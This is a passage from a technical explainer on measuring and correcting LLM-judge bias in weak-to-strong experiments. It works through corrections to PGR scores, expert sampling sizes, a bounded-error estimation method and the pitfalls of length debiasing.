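Nearly all of the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, even when the answers came from the same group of models. An experimenter would get more accurate grades by training a judge on earlier models' answers to the test questions, but would first need expert verdicts on those questions.

### Checking the judge on each model

The easiest precaution is to choose a judge that isn't related to the strong model. Li and colleagues count two models as related if they are the same model, if they belong to the same family, or if one was built from the other or trained on its outputs. They found more bias when the relation was closer. Developers rarely disclose all of their training data, so outsiders can't be sure that a judge is unrelated. Even an unrelated judge may share the strong model's errors, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues found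 with capable models from different developers. A second precaution is to use one judge for the training labels and another for the final test, so that the ceiling model can't learn the biases of the judge that grades it.

To find out whether the judge is uneven across the three models, experts have to grade a random sample of each model's outputs. The samples should cover the same prompts, and the experts shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. The sampling has to be random because a sample of disputed cases would overstate the judge's errors by an unknown amount. Some experts should also grade without the rubric to catch errors that no criterion covers.

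The correction can be simple. Take the example where the judge reports 48 for the supervisor, 63 for the student and 72 for the ceiling. A large enough sample would show that it overrates the supervisor by 8 points, the student by 8 and the ceiling by 2. Subtracting these bonuses gives 40, 55 and 70 again, and a PGR of 0.50. Equal bonuses for the supervisor and the student still distort PGR if the ceiling's bonus is different.

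Correcting the scores can change PGR only if *s* and *f* are estimated separately for each model. Pooling the three samples would give a single *s* and *f* for every score. The formula for recovering a true score is (measured − f) / (s − f), so if *s* and *f* are the same for all three models, they cancel out of PGR again. The corrected scores might be closer to the truth on average, but PGR would have the same error as before.

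Separate estimates need many expert verdicts. Suppose experts grade 1,000 criteria for each model (about 90 HealthBench answers). If PGR came from those verdicts alone and the criteria were independent, its 95% interval would be about ±0.12 for a 30-point gap and ±0.38 for a 10-point gap. Criteria for the same answer aren't fully independent, so the real intervals would be wider. With a 10-point gap, it would be hard to distinguish a student that recovered a quarter of the gap from one that recovered half.

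Combining the experts' sample with the judge's verdicts on a much larger set of outputs can narrow these intervals. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes a way to do this for one model at a time:

1. Experts and the judge both grade a small random sample of the model's outputs. The judge alone grades a much larger set.
2. The small sample gives a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates.
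3. A program looks for the true score and the error rates that best explain both sets of verdicts, with each error rate confined to its range.

The ranges matter most when the sample is small. Without them, the program may return implausible error rates that happen to fit the data. For example, suppose experts find 45 unmet criteria in a sample of the student's answers, and the judge passed 9 of them. The best single estimate of *f* is 0.2, but the method would allow values from about 0.15 to 0.28. This range nearly includes 0.3, the value that changed PGR from 0.50 to 0.625, so a sample of this size would be barely large enough to detect the problem.

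In tests on synthetic and real data, the method's mean squared error was up to 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A second version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates separately in each group. Its mean squared error was up to 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative, which would make a typical error about a sixth smaller. This version suits rubrics better because judges are more accurate on some criteria than on others. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels. But the estimate is biased if the true error rates lie outside the chosen ranges.

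*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. Reference answers and rubrics may help a weak-to-strong experiment most by making the judge more accurate than that model.

Some teams instead try to remove a known bias without expert verdicts, for example by adjusting scores for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows why this can backfire. The adjustment helped on data where people didn't share the judge's preference for long answers. But on SummEval's news summaries, people also tended to score longer summaries higher, with a correlation of 0.79. Adjusting for length there lowered the judge's success rate at picking out the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. If a ceiling's answers are longer than its supervisor's because they contain more of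 what a patient needs, the same adjustment would shrink a real gap between their scores.
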